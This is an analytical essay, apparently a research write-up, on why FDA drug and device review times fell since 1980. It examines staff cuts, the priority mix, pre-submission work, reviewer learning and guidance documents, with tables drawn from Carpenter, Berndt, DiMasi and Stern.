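The drug center lost about 18% of its staff. An 18% cut to the roughly 1,300 staff in Carpenter and colleagues' sample would be about 235 people, which by their estimate implies reviews about eight months longer. Applying the estimate directly to the number of people lost would give 36 months, but that is an unfair test because the center is now several times larger than it was in their data.

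FDA drug reviews mostly kept their pace in 2025 despite large staff cuts. Zachary Brennan of Endpoints News, a biotech news outlet, examined all 53 new drugs and biologics approved that year ("2025's huge FDA staff cuts mostly didn't impact new drug review timelines," January 8, 2026). According to a summary of his article by the FDA Group, a consulting firm (*FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*), only two of the 53 reviews took more than 12 months after the FDA had accepted the application, and in both cases the FDA had extended the deadline to examine new data. More than 20 drugs won approval in eight months or less. These results agree with the medians that Silverman reported.

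These results cover only approved drugs. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets found that 78% of approvals for new drugs and new uses of existing drugs came on time in the second half of 2025, compared with the usual 85% to 90%. They blamed the drop on short staffing.

The effects of losing staff could easily take a year or more to appear. A standard application approved in December 2025 had probably reached the FDA around December 2024, so reviewers had done part of the work before the layoffs. About two-thirds of the drug center's net loss of staff came in the last quarter of the fiscal year, from July to September. But Steven Grossman, a consultant, told Eglovitch that many of the people who officially left in that quarter had retired, been laid off or gone on leave months earlier.

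Hours worked are a better guide. The FDA's report to Congress counts the staff time spent on PDUFA work, treating 2,080 hours as one full-time employee. In the Office of New Drugs, which houses the drug center's review divisions, that time fell by less than 2%, from about 1,334 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2024 to 1,313 in 2025. The support offices and the rest of the center may have lost more, but the review divisions had little reduction in staff time that could have affected approvals for most of 2025.

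The FDA might also protect its deadlines by neglecting other work. Fewer or worse meetings with companies about trial designs, for example, would affect applications that arrive years later but would not slow any review in 2025. There is no clear sign of such neglect yet. The FDA met 25 of its 32 goals for meetings and other procedures in fiscal year 2024 and was on target for 24 of 31 in 2025, according to preliminary data. BioCentury's *2026 regulatory outlook* (2026), a commentary in a biotech publication, predicts that the damage from lost expertise will accumulate and be harder to reverse by the time it is obvious.

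The FDA has been slow to rebuild its staff. In fiscal year 2025 it filled only 24 of the extra posts promised under the 2022 renewal, down from 100 the year before. Grossman calculated that the two centers' remaining staff would need to be 20% more productive to do the same work, and thought this would take several years even if it were possible. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. Standard applications for new active ingredients that arrived just after the largest departures, in October 2025, were not due for a decision until October 2026. Reviews from 2026 and 2027 will therefore be a much better test of how far the FDA's speed depends on its staff.

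## How much came from a different mix of drugs and from work done before the application?

Review times can also fall because the applications change. More of them may be for priority drugs, or companies may prepare them better and avoid a second review cycle. The shift toward priority drugs explains very little of the large fall in the 1990s, though it may explain most of the small fall since 2012. Fewer refusals probably mattered more for standard drugs after 2000.

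### Priority and standard drugs

In the study of 1,355 drugs approved from 1980 to 2022, the median review time was 8.1 months for priority drugs and 18.2 months for standard ones. If priority drugs go from a minority to a majority of approvals, the overall median can fall toward 8.1 months even if neither type of review gets faster.

That is not what happened in the 1990s, because review times fell steeply on both tracks:

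| Approval date | Median for priority drugs (months) | Median for standard drugs (months) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 to October 1992 | 21.6 | 33.5 |
| October 1992 to November 1997 | 12.1 | 22.9 |
| November 1997 to June 2002 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| June 2002 to September 2007 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| September 2007 to July 2012 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| July 2012 to August 2017 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| August 2017 to December 2022 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

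Between the first period and the last, the median fell by 63% for priority drugs and 64% for standard drugs. The overall median fell by 70%, so a change in the mix of the two can explain only a small part of the drop.

The published figures are consistent with this. The share of approved drugs that had used at least one expedited program or special designation was 49.0% before PDUFA, 49.7% from 1992 to 2012, and 74.4% from 2012 to 2022. It rose by less than one percentage point between the first two periods, while the overall median review time halved.

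A rough calculation shows how much the mix could have contributed over the whole period. It averages the medians of the two tracks, using the shares above as weights:

| Mix of drugs | Speed on each track | Weighted average (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Before PDUFA | Before PDUFA | 27.7 |
| 2012–2022 | Before PDUFA | 24.6 |
| Before PDUFA | 2012–2022 | 10.0 |
| 2012–2022 | 2012–2022 | 9.0 |

At the old speeds, the new mix of drugs shortens reviews by about 3 months, or 16% of the total fall. At the new speeds, it shortens them by only 1 month, or 5%. These estimates average two medians, which doesn't give the exact overall median, but the results for the old mix at the old speeds and the new mix at the new speeds are within about a month of the actual figures, 26.6 and 9.9 months.

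The shares are an imperfect measure. They include orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, but orphan status does not shorten the FDA's deadline, and Berndt and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to review time. Most of the programs counted in the 2012–2022 figure did not exist before PDUFA, and priority status had no deadline until 1992. Congress also loosened some criteria in 2012.

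The types of drugs can also change while the share stays constant. Cancer and immune-system drugs rose from 9% of approvals before PDUFA to 19% in 1992–2012, while heart drugs fell from 18% to 8%. But Berndt and colleagues controlled for both priority status and type of disease, and still credited PDUFA with most of the fall in review times.

The mix of drugs matters more after 2012. The overall median review time fell from 10.6 months in 2012–2017 to 8.1 months in 2017–2022, but the median on each review track did not change. The most likely explanation is that more drugs were on the priority track, though review times for priority drugs also became less spread out.

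The FDA's counts of applications support this. Priority applications rose from 26% of those filed in fiscal years 2014–2016 to 42% in 2020–2022, according to figures in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2023*. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* shows that the share fell to 37% in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. This fall could help explain why the overall median has risen again. These counts include new versions of existing drugs.

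Priority drugs might be quicker to review because the evidence for them is clearer, rather than because their deadline is shorter. Priority review vouchers offer a partial test. Since 2007 the FDA has awarded them to companies that develop drugs for certain neglected diseases, and a company can sell its voucher or use it on another drug that would not otherwise qualify for priority review. Pink Sheet's *Priority Review Vouchers Post Lower Average Approval Times Than Priority NMEs* reports that drugs with these vouchers won approval 3.9 months sooner on average than new drugs under standard review. The priority and standard deadlines are four months apart, so the deadline could account for almost all of the difference. But companies may save their vouchers for strong applications, which could also explain the faster approvals.

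If the deadline does have this effect, some drugs reached the market about four months sooner because the FDA put them on the faster track, so the growing share of priority drugs reflects a real speedup as well as a change in the average.

### Work that moved ahead of the application

Companies now ask the FDA for a lot of advice before they apply. In fiscal year 2025 they made 309 requests for meetings at the end of a trial phase and about 4,600 requests for other advice, not counting urgent meetings about stalled projects. They filed only 157 applications that year. The total number of these requests had risen by 20% since fiscal year 2023, mostly because of requests for two types of meeting that the FDA introduced that year. Many requests concern drugs that companies will never submit for approval, and FDA staff answer many of them in writing.

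Rolling review lets reviewers start reading before an application is complete. Under fast-track designation, introduced in 1997, a company can send finished parts, such as the animal data, while it completes the rest. The deadline clock starts only when the last part arrives, so time spent reviewing the earlier parts does not count toward the deadline. About 26% of the drugs approved since 1997 have had this designation. Berndt and colleagues did not analyze rolling submissions but expected their effect up to 2002 to be small. Few drugs had used the fast track by then, and early studies found little gain over ordinary priority status.

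In 2012 Congress added breakthrough therapy designation, for drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. FDA staff give the companies developing these drugs intensive advice on their trials, and senior managers get involved, so reviewers may know a drug well by the time the company applies for approval. About a quarter of the drugs approved from then until 2022 had the designation.

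FDA performance figures leave out applications that fail the completeness check and those that companies withdraw within the first 60 days. A badly prepared application that might otherwise have spent years under review may therefore never appear in them.

### Approval at the first attempt

Good preparation can save the most time by preventing a refusal. Suppose the FDA refuses a standard drug with a new active ingredient at its 12-month deadline. If the company resubmits with significant new data, the FDA aims to review the resubmission within six months, according to Pink Sheet's *User Fee Goal Dates*. Even if the company resubmitted the next day, approval could come as late as month 18, and a new trial could add years. If the company instead sends a major amendment during the first review, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months. Approval might then come at month 15, without a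 second review cycle.

The share of applications that the FDA approves in the first review cycle has shown no lasting rise since fiscal year 2013. It has ranged from 69% to 92% for priority applications and from 50% to 68% for standard ones. Preliminary rates for priority and standard applications were 81% and 52% in fiscal year 2022, and 76% and 68% in fiscal year 2024. The FDA's wording leaves unclear whether the priority rate covers all priority applications or only those that eventually won approval, which would make the rate higher.

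When the first-cycle approval rate is close to 50%, a small change in it can greatly change the median approval time. If the FDA approves 52% of standard applications in the first cycle, the median application is approved by about month 12. If the rate drops to 48%, the median application needs a second cycle, and the median time jumps to 18 months or more. The published medians are less sensitive than this because they leave out drugs that are never approved, so first-cycle approvals make up a larger share of the total.

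The median for standard drugs seems to have made such a jump in the other direction. It was 17.8 months in 2002–2007, when the target for a first decision was 10 months. The FDA generally met its targets, so it had probably refused most of these drugs at least once. By 2012–2017 the median was 12.0 months, the same as the new target, which suggests that at least half of the approved drugs needed only one review cycle.

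Yet the 2012 renewal of PDUFA gave the FDA more time for each first decision. It started the clock later for new active ingredients and biologics, which in effect added two months to both targets. It also brought more contact between reviewers and companies during the review. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA V 'Program' First-Cycle Approval Rates Significantly Higher For All Applications* reported in December 2016 that first-cycle approvals had become more common under the new system. For standard drugs, a slower first cycle may therefore have led to faster approval overall. Priority drugs had less to gain because their median was already close to the six-month target, and that median rose to 8.0 months.

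Companies could have avoided many of the faults that delay approval, such as testing the wrong patients, measuring the wrong outcome, failing to find the best dose, leaving doubts about side effects, or making errors in the labeling. Factories can also fail inspection. Companies usually choose the patients, outcome and dose when they plan the phase 3 trials, years before the application, so a reviewer who finds a mistake in month 9 of the review can do little except refuse the drug. The company and the FDA have a chance to catch such mistakes earlier, when they meet at the end of phase 2.

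### Did the whole path to market get shorter?

Earlier advice could shorten reviews but still leave patients waiting longer if companies had to run longer trials to follow it. Berndt and colleagues examined this using 621 drugs for which they knew when the company had applied to start human trials. The time between that application and the application for approval is typically two to four times as long as the review. They found that this time was growing by about 2.6% a year, other things being equal.

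For a drug that spends six years in trials, a 2.6% annual increase adds almost two months a year. The older downward trend of 1.7% a year shortened a 27-month review by only about half a month a year. So before PDUFA, development was probably lengthening by more time each year than reviews were shortening.

Berndt and colleagues conclude that PDUFA had no appreciable effect on development time, but their estimates leave some doubt. For 1997–2002, their equation implies that development time fell by about 1.5% a year instead of growing by 2.6%. The change in trend was statistically significant, although they thought the decline itself probably was not. Something may have stopped development time from growing in those years, though it may not have been PDUFA.

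They also tested whether drugs that spent longer in development had shorter reviews, as one might expect if work had moved from one stage to the other. They found virtually no relationship. This is only weak evidence against such a move, because complicated drugs may take longer at both stages, which would hide the trade-off.

Jonathan Darrow and colleagues examined more recent data in a 2020 article in the medical journal JAMA. They found that the time from permission to start human trials until approval stayed at about eight years from 1983 to 2017, even though review times fell from more than three years to less than one. Longer trials must have roughly offset the faster reviews. Companies may have run longer trials because they were tackling harder diseases, so the FDA did not necessarily cause this by doing more of its own work before the application. Either way, the fall in review times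 greatly overstates how much sooner a new drug reached patients after its first human trial.

### Reviews in weeks

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot program meant to cut reviews from 10 to 12 months to one or two. A drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, including affordability, large unmet medical needs and moving production to the United States. Unlike the older vouchers, these apply to one named product and companies cannot sell them. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

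The target of one to two months covers only the review. The FDA's *FAQs* describe a period of about 60 days before submission, a shortened completeness check of 14 to 21 days, and then a review of 30 to 60 days. The full process should therefore take 104 to 141 days, or about three and a half to four and a half months. Companies must send manufacturing data and proposed labeling at least 60 days before the final part of the application, according to *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*. After its first experience with the vouchers, the FDA asked new recipients to do even more before submission.

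Even with those 60 days included, the planned process takes about half as long as the eight months of a normal priority review, which has preparation of its own. The choice of drugs also helps, because reviewers already know a lot about some of them. Jama Pitman, a regulatory strategist at a psychedelics research organization, told BioSpace that only "about five or so" were new drugs for urgent unmet needs (*9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*). Others were already on the market, such as the antibiotic Augmentin XR, which won a voucher for domestic manufacturing. One of the approvals was for a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

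Some of the approvals were for new treatments, including the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss. The voucher's effect is harder to judge for daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug, because its review took about as long as is typical for breakthrough cancer drugs under existing procedures. The industry group PhRMA has also argued that the program relies heavily on the FDA's existing tools for faster review, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

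A voucher did not guarantee a quick approval. *CNPV dashboard*, an unofficial tracker, lists a delayed decision on the diabetes drug Tzield and the FDA's refusal in February 2026 to approve bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder. Twelve approvals are too few to show whether the extra attention slowed other reviews.

Critics objected to the program's speed and to how the FDA chose the drugs. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," according to RAPS's *DIA*. The consumer group CSPI (2026) found that 10 of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House.

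The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program, although the health department says it is continuing. Nine drugs remain in the program, and McGovern writes that the FDA's career scientists again control their review timelines.

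## Did the FDA get faster because it gained experience?

Experience probably made some FDA reviews faster, but there is little evidence that it caused much of the overall drop in review times. The best evidence that it helped is that companies with many past applications won approval sooner than newcomers, even after accounting for company size. That advantage halved after PDUFA, when reviews were speeding up most. Later drugs for a disease were not approved faster than earlier ones, and the FDA divisions that approved more drugs were not generally quicker.

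### What earlier reviews could teach

Both the FDA and the companies could learn from past reviews. Each kind of learning would leave a different pattern in the data:

| What earlier reviews provide | How this saves time | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents | Reviewers don't have to settle the same question twice | Divisions that have handled more applications are faster, even on new kinds of drugs |
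| Knowledge of a drug class | Reviewers know which side effects to look for | Later drugs in a class are faster than the first, under the same deadline |
| Knowledge of a company | Reviewers know how far to trust its data | Companies with more past applications are faster, but lose some of this advantage when reviewers leave |
| Companies' knowledge of the FDA | Applications have fewer faults | Companies with more past applications get fewer refusals, whoever reviews them |

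Learning can also slow reviews down. Once reviewers discover that one drug damages the liver, they have a reason to check every later drug in its class for the same problem.

### How much room was there for gradual causes?

Learning builds up slowly, so it should show up as a gradual decline. By Berndt and colleagues' estimate, review times were falling by 1.7% a year before PDUFA. If that rate had applied from 1980 to 2022, it would have cut the median from 32.5 months to about 16:

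32.5 × 0.983⁴² ≈ 15.8

In that case, gradual causes alone would have shortened reviews by almost 17 months, out of an actual fall of 21.5. This is not an estimate of the effect of learning, though it looks like strong support for Salvador's argument.

The 1.7% estimate is imprecise. At the low end of its confidence interval, the same calculation gives 31 months in 2022, and at the high end it gives 8 months. Gradual causes could therefore explain anywhere from almost none of the fall to more than all of it.

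The trend also reflects other gradual changes, such as those in staff numbers, computers and the quality of companies' trials. Carpenter's 2003 study of staffing suggests that hiring alone might account for the trend. Learning also shortens only the time reviewers spend working on an application, and much of the delay was time applications spent waiting for review. Before 1992, applications could sit unexamined for months or even years, according to *An FDA Report Card* (DiMasi, Milne and Tabarrok, 2014).

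The trend would not necessarily have continued after 1992. By then, it would have taken only about 6 months off the 1980 figure. The other 11 months of the estimated reduction depend on assuming that the trend continued for 30 more years. A steady decline of 1.7% a year would have cut the median from about 12 months in 2000 to about 8 in 2022, but the actual 2022 median was 11. Experience may still have made the work easier in those years without making approvals faster, because the FDA had little reason to finish before its deadlines.

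Most of the fall in review times came in the late 1980s and the 1990s, which doesn't suggest gradual learning either. *Policy Punctuations and Regulatory Drug Review* (Ceccoli, 2003) describes the fall as a "punctuation", a political science term for a burst of change after a long period of stability.

The FDA also had a lot of experience by 1980. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) reports that the agency approved more than 1,500 new drugs between 1950 and the early 2000s. Roughly 800 of those approvals probably came before 1980. Adding the 1,355 from 1980 to 2022 multiplies the total by about 2.7, which is less than one and a half doublings. For experience alone to explain the fall in review times, each doubling would have had to cut them by about half. Yet review times probably rose between the 1950s and 1980, when the total was doubling much more often.

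### A regulator that learns while it waits

Carpenter's paper uses a mathematical model to examine whether a regulator would favor large, established companies even if they had no political influence over it. In the model, approving a dangerous drug damages the regulator's reputation, and a later recall does not repair it. The regulator therefore benefits from waiting for more evidence, but waiting also has a downside because patients and companies press for approval.

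During the review, the regulator watches for harm in the trial data:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the total harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, and σz(t) is random noise. The regulator begins with a rough estimate of μ, with variance V, and revises it as evidence arrives. By time t, the variance has fallen to:

S(t) = 1 / (1/V + t/σ²)

The regulator approves a drug when its estimate of the drug's danger drops below a threshold, which for some drugs never happens. The threshold is strict at first and loosens as S(t) shrinks, because the regulator has less left to learn by waiting.

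This is learning about one product, and it is why reviews take time. It doesn't make the next review faster, because the next drug has its own unknown danger. A reviewer who had learned how to review better would get more information out of each month's work, and so would have a smaller σ for every later drug. Carpenter assumes that σ is the same for all products, so nobody in the model gets better at reviewing. Even a smaller σ would not always bring faster approval, because a noisy estimate sometimes drops below the threshold by chance.

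The model does let the regulator learn about companies. A drug's danger depends partly on how careful its maker is, and the regulator can judge that from the maker's earlier products. If a company has M approved products and no others under review, the starting variance is:

V = s + 1/(1 + M)

where s is the uncertainty about the drug itself. Suppose that s is 1, σ² is 10, and time is in months. The table shows how long the regulator would need to reduce its uncertainty to 0.5:

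| Company's approved products | Starting variance | Months to reach a variance of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 13.3 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 10.9 |
| 29 | 1.03 | 10.3 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the benefit shrinks quickly. The first approved product saves 1.7 months, while the last 20 together save about half a month. The model also implies that a company with a slightly worse safety record than average can get faster approval than an unknown one, because the regulator knows what to expect from it.

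### Companies with a track record

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested whether such familiarity matters. They collected review times for 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including drugs the FDA had not approved. Their main comparisons use the 459 drugs for which they also had the company's sales figures.

The FDA approved drugs from large companies faster. After 15 months, it had approved more than 40% of applications from the companies with the highest sales, but only 15% of those from small companies.

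The researchers measured familiarity by counting each company's earlier applications. Each earlier application was associated with a review about half a month shorter. Reviews for companies with the most earlier applications (30) were 15 to 18 months shorter than reviews for companies with the fewest. Including this count in the analysis reduced the apparent effect of company size by about 30%, and including mergers as well reduced it by up to 55%.

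The main rival explanation was that large companies got faster reviews because they had more political influence. If so, companies that spent more on lobbying should also have won approval faster. They did, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for past applications. This test is fairly weak, because the researchers had lobbying figures only for 1997 and 1998 and applied them to the whole period. Political influence should also have favored American and long-established companies, but foreign companies won approval about two months sooner and older companies waited longer.

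Berndt and colleagues expected American companies to get faster reviews because those companies would know the FDA better. Their reviews were about 7% shorter, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nationality is also a poor measure of experience, since a large foreign company may have applied to the FDA dozens of times.

The count of past applications is a better measure, though it may still exaggerate the effect of familiarity. Carpenter and colleagues did not control for priority status, because they thought that companies and patients' groups influenced who received it. Companies with more past applications were more likely to get priority, so some of their advantage may come from faster priority reviews or from better drugs.

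It is also unclear whether the FDA came to know the companies or the companies learned to write better applications. Carpenter and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because past applications mattered more for merged companies than for others. They reason that a merged company already knows how to deal with the FDA, while the FDA has to get to know the new company. This argument is not very convincing. Merged companies won approval about seven months sooner than others, perhaps because they had experienced staff from both of the old companies.

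The effect is too small to explain most of the fall in review times, regardless of who learned. If each additional application shortens review by half a month, going from a company's first application to the sample average of 6.6 shortens it by just under three months. The average reduction across all FDA reviews would be smaller, because new companies keep applying.

The effect also weakened when reviews were speeding up most. Each past application was associated with a review about 3.2% shorter before PDUFA and 1.5% shorter afterward. The new deadlines may have given the FDA less reason to treat companies differently. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this idea to Olson but do not test it.

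### Later drugs for the same disease

If reviewers learn from each drug, the tenth drug for a disease should be faster to review than the first. Carpenter and colleagues found no sign of this. They sorted drugs by disease, using more than 300 diseases, and counted how many drugs the FDA had already approved for each. In their simplest comparison, each earlier drug added about 0.2 months to the next review, so the tenth drug took about two months longer than the first.

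The difference disappeared among drugs in the same broad category, such as cancer or heart disease. Later drugs took about as long to review as earlier ones. The margin of error is small enough that a net reduction in review time of more than about 8% between the first and tenth drugs is unlikely.

In Carpenter's model, a regulator approves the first drug for a disease faster than later ones, sometimes even when the later ones are better. Patients with no treatment press hard for one, and the pressure eases once they have something that works. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, quickly in 1987, but later AIDS drugs took longer, at least until 1992. Zucker (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, suggests that the first companies in a market may also get faster approval because they have captured the regulator.

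The evidence for patient pressure is mixed. Drugs for diseases with heavy newspaper coverage tended to be reviewed faster, as the theory predicts. But well-funded patients' groups seemed to make the most difference when many drugs for their disease were already on sale, whereas the theory predicts they would matter most for the first drug. That result comes from only 184 drugs.

These findings are evidence against a simple learning effect, but they don't rule one out. Later drugs for a disease are less likely to qualify for priority review, which could hide the effect of learning. Two drugs for the same disease may also work in completely different ways, so reviewing one teaches the FDA little about the other.

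### Differences between review divisions

The FDA's drug center divides its reviewers by type of disease, so comparing the divisions is another way to look for the effects of experience. DiMasi and colleagues compared review times in 12 divisions for 184 drugs approved from 2004 to 2012. The median was under 200 days in the cancer and antiviral divisions and nearly 600 days in neurology.

The table covers the two fastest divisions and four of the slower ones. The report does not list the numbers of drugs approved, but they can be calculated from its percentages.

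| Division | Drugs approved, 2004–12 | Mean review time (months) | Priority drugs | Mean review cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 45 | 6.7 | 86% | 1.04 |
| Antiviral | 11 | 7.2 | 73% | 1.09 |
| Metabolism and hormones | 19 | 14.5 | 16% | 1.32 |
| Psychiatry | 8 | 16.4 | 0% | 2.00 |
| Neurology | 15 | 20.9 | 33% | 1.73 |
| Heart and kidney | 15 | 25.3 | 40% | 1.60 |

The cancer division was the fastest and approved by far the most drugs, as one would expect if experience mattered, but among the other 11 divisions, those with more approvals were not faster. The antiviral division, for example, was almost as fast as the cancer division with only 11 approvals, fewer than neurology had. The number of approvals is only a rough measure of experience, since it leaves out refused drugs and everything before 2004.

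DiMasi and colleagues argue that the fast divisions were more productive, though they did not study experience. Cancer reviewers oversaw almost twice the average number of drugs in human trials per person, and the antiviral division had 54% more applications per person than average. They also found no sign that the faster divisions had simpler drugs or paid less attention to safety. The ranking of divisions hardly changed when they used only the years 2008 to 2012, so the slow divisions were not obviously catching up.

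The FDA disagreed that productivity was the cause. It attributed the differences to how much innovation there was in each field and how well scientists understood the diseases, according to Pink Sheet's *Once More, With Statistics*. FDA staff also published evidence on the question in Schick, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *What drives differences in review times among CDER divisions?*

GAO examined the dispute in 2020, using 637 applications that companies submitted in fiscal years 2014 to 2018. It found that review times differed between divisions mainly because their applications had different deadlines. In the anti-infective division, 56% of applications had priority status, compared with 6% in the skin and dental division. After GAO allowed for deadlines and the use of expedited programs, average review times in most divisions were within two weeks of each other.

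This leaves little room for differences in experience to affect action time, but GAO's main comparison only covers the time to the FDA's first decision, while DiMasi and colleagues measured the full time to approval. The four-month gap between priority and standard deadlines cannot by itself explain why neurology drugs took 14 months longer than cancer drugs. Much of the difference must come from refusals, since approved neurology drugs needed an average of 1.73 review cycles and hardly any cancer drug needed a second. Experience could reduce refusals if it helps companies avoid mistakes or gives reviewers the confidence to approve. But cancer drugs could equally be refused less often because it is easier to show that they work than to show that a drug for Alzheimer's disease does.

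### When experienced reviewers leave

Researchers could use staff turnover to separate what the FDA has learned from what companies have learned. If individual reviewers hold the FDA's knowledge of a company, the company's advantage from past applications should shrink when those reviewers leave. If the company has learned to prepare better applications, it should keep its advantage. Carpenter and colleagues describe this kind of test as the genuine one, but they did not run it.

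Carpenter assumes in his model that the regulator never forgets. In practice, officials who leave take their knowledge of companies and past cases with them, and their replacements need time to acquire it. Carpenter suggests that turnover might therefore help large companies, since new reviewers would already know them by reputation. The paper has no data on this conjecture.

Testing the effect of reviewers' own experience would require records of who worked on each application and how many they had handled before. DiMasi and colleagues had data only on how many staff each division had in 2011, not how long they had worked there. The staff departures in 2025 could provide a good test. If experience matters, a division that lost veteran reviewers should slow down more than one that lost the same number of recent hires.

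## Do guidance documents and standard procedures shorten reviews?

Guidance documents probably shorten reviews of products that the FDA has no settled way to assess. The best evidence comes from high-risk medical devices, whose reviews became about 40% shorter after the FDA published its criteria. But that estimate is based on only 15 approvals after the criteria appeared, and it may not apply to drugs. Most of the fall in drug review times happened before the FDA standardized its guidance or required companies to apply electronically.

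### How guidance could save time

Once the FDA has reviewed a few products of one kind, its staff can write guidance on which tests they want, how long a trial should follow patients and what results they will accept. The next company can then run the right trial and present its results in the expected form, and the reviewer doesn't have to work out how to judge them.

How much time guidance saves depends on what would have gone wrong without it. Suppose a company follows patients with a new heart implant for six months, and the reviewer decides halfway through the review that 12 months are necessary. The company has to collect more data, and the wait counts as review time. With guidance, the company would have known to collect 12 months of data before applying. The review would have been shorter, but patients might not have received the implant any sooner, because the extra six months would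 have come before the application instead. Guidance saves much more time if the company would otherwise have had to run a new trial.

Stern (2014) retells an extreme case in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular believed the FDA was about to approve its device for shrinking enlarged hearts. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

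Stern distinguishes technological uncertainty, about how a device works in the body, from uncertainty about what an application should contain and how to judge it. Guidance mainly reduces the second kind. For example, a reviewer may understand how a heart valve works but have no agreed standard for how many patients a trial needs.

### The first device of its kind

The main study of this question is *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by Ariel Stern, an economist at Harvard Business School. The data, which the 2014 version describes in detail, cover 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and silicone breast implants, for which companies applied for FDA approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA gained the power to regulate devices only in 1976. The agency sorts devices into narrow categories called product codes, each for devices with a similar design and purpose, and the 847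 devices fall into 249 of these codes.

Stern's model of review time has two parts:

review time = time expected from the product's characteristics + D

D is an extra delay that applies only to the earliest devices in a product code, when nobody has settled how to assess them. The characteristics include the medical specialty, the company, the year, whether the device had priority, and how many of the company's earlier applications had been approved. Including earlier approvals separates the effect of a device's order in the product code from the effect of the company's own experience with the FDA.

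The first device in a product code took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer to review than the first follower, which is the first device whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the original. The 34% comes from an equation that uses the logarithm of review time, so the exact figure is closer to 40% (e^0.34 ≈ 1.40). Among drugs, Stern found that later ones took slightly longer than the first.

Later devices in each code were reviewed faster than the first, but when Stern left out the first device, the order of the rest made no clear difference to their review times. If reviewers had become a little faster with every device, the fifth should have been reviewed faster than the third. It seems that the first approval resolved most of the open questions and later ones added little. The FDA often publishes guidance only after approving several similar devices, so the precedent, rather than guidance,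 probably explains most of this early gain.

The comparison between first devices and followers has a weakness. It includes only 342 devices across 249 product codes, each with one first device, so only about 100 can be followers and more than half of the first devices had no follower to compare with. Devices that no competitor imitates may be unusually hard to assess, and would then take longer to review for reasons unrelated to being first. The data also leave out devices that companies abandoned before approval.

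The company that goes first pays for the delay, and its competitors benefit from the questions it settles. Stern estimates that a 7.2-month delay costs about $6.7 million or more, out of the roughly $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that they made only 6.9% to 17.2% of pioneering devices, depending on the definition of "small."

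### Was the delay due to new technology?

Reviewers might need longer to understand a new technology. Stern tested this with heart and blood-vessel devices, because the FDA sometimes gives a modified version of a familiar device a new product code. The modified device is then the first in its code, even though reviewers already know the technology. For example, the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electric pulses, in the 1980s. From the late 1990s onward, it gave some later designs, including one with two electrodes in the heart, their own codes.

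Stern grouped 36 product codes into eight broader categories, such as stents, pacemakers and heart valves. Being the first device in a product code added 5.3 months to the review, after accounting for whether the device was also first in its broader category. Being first in the broader category added no further time. Stern concludes that the delay was largely unrelated to technical novelty.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. There were only eight broader categories, so only about eight devices can have had truly new technology. The estimated effect of novelty was a saving of 1.1 months, with a standard error of 5.6 months, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of about 12 months to a delay of about 10. The results show that a new product code brings a delay even for familiar technology, but they can't rule out a further large delay for unfamiliar technology.

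### Reviews before and after guidance

The more direct test of guidance compares reviews before and after the FDA published its criteria. Stern reports that approval times for nine device types fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. These nine types are separate product codes, but only four guidance documents covered them:

| Device type | Guidance published | Product codes | Average review before (months) | Average review after (months) | Approvals, before and after |
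|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 1 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 1 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 3 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 4 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |

Stents hold arteries open, and drug-eluting stents also release a drug that helps stop the artery from narrowing again. Catheter ablation devices destroy small areas of heart tissue that cause irregular rhythms. Reviews became shorter in all four groups, which is encouraging, but the table contains 64 approvals, only 15 of them after the guidance. Review times for heart devices in general have a standard deviation of about 13 months. If these four groups varied that much, the standard error of the difference between the 49 earlier and 15 later approvals would be about 3.8 months (13 × √(1/49 + 1/15)), so chance could account for a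 good part of a 6-month drop.

Other changes could also have made the later reviews faster. Device makers began paying user fees in 2003 in return for FDA commitments on performance, according to Endovascular Today's *FDA Response to Medical Device Regulatory Challenges*. All the approvals after guidance therefore came under the fee system, while some of the approvals before guidance probably didn't. The averages in the table aren't adjusted for this difference.

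Slow reviews may also be missing from the later group. Stern ended the main data with applications from 2007 because only the quickest reviews of more recent applications would have finished. The FDA published the four guidance documents between 2008 and 2010, so this test has to include later approvals, probably without a similar safeguard. A heart valve submitted in 2011 and still under review when Stern collected the data would not appear in it.

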